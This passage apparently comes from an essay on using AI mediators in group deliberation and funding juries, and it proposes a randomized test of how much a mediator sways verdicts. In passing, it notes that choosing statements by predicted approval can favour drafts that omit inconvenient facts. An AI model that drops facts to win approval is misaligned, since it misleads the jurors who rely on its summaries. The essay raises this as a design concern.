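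Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to converge. This is good evidence that the system can produce statements people accept, but not that participants came closer to what they would believe with better information. Selecting statements by predicted approval also resembles best-of-n sampling from a reward model, so a draft that mentions an inconvenient fact about a popular project may score lower than one that leaves it out.

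For a funding jury, an AI mediator could have a narrower job. It could list the facts jurors disagree about, ask for evidence and make sure the majority responds to a minority's arguments. It should not propose a winner or a multiplier. Jurors could correct its summary before entering their private verdicts.

The mediator's choice of questions could still influence the jurors. To measure this, the organizers can randomly assign panels to mediators built on different language models, or to a human mediator, and have every panel judge the same pairs. Suppose panels typically give the compiler a multiplier of 1.5 with one mediator and 2.25 with another. The choice of mediator would then matter as much as the shared bias that the discussion was supposed to remove. If each panel's average has the variance of five independent verdicts, about six panels per mediator would make that difference twice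 its standard error. The organizers should run this test before they use mediated verdicts to rank entrants, because an entrant built on the same language model as the mediator may be especially good at predicting the verdicts that the mediator's panels reach.
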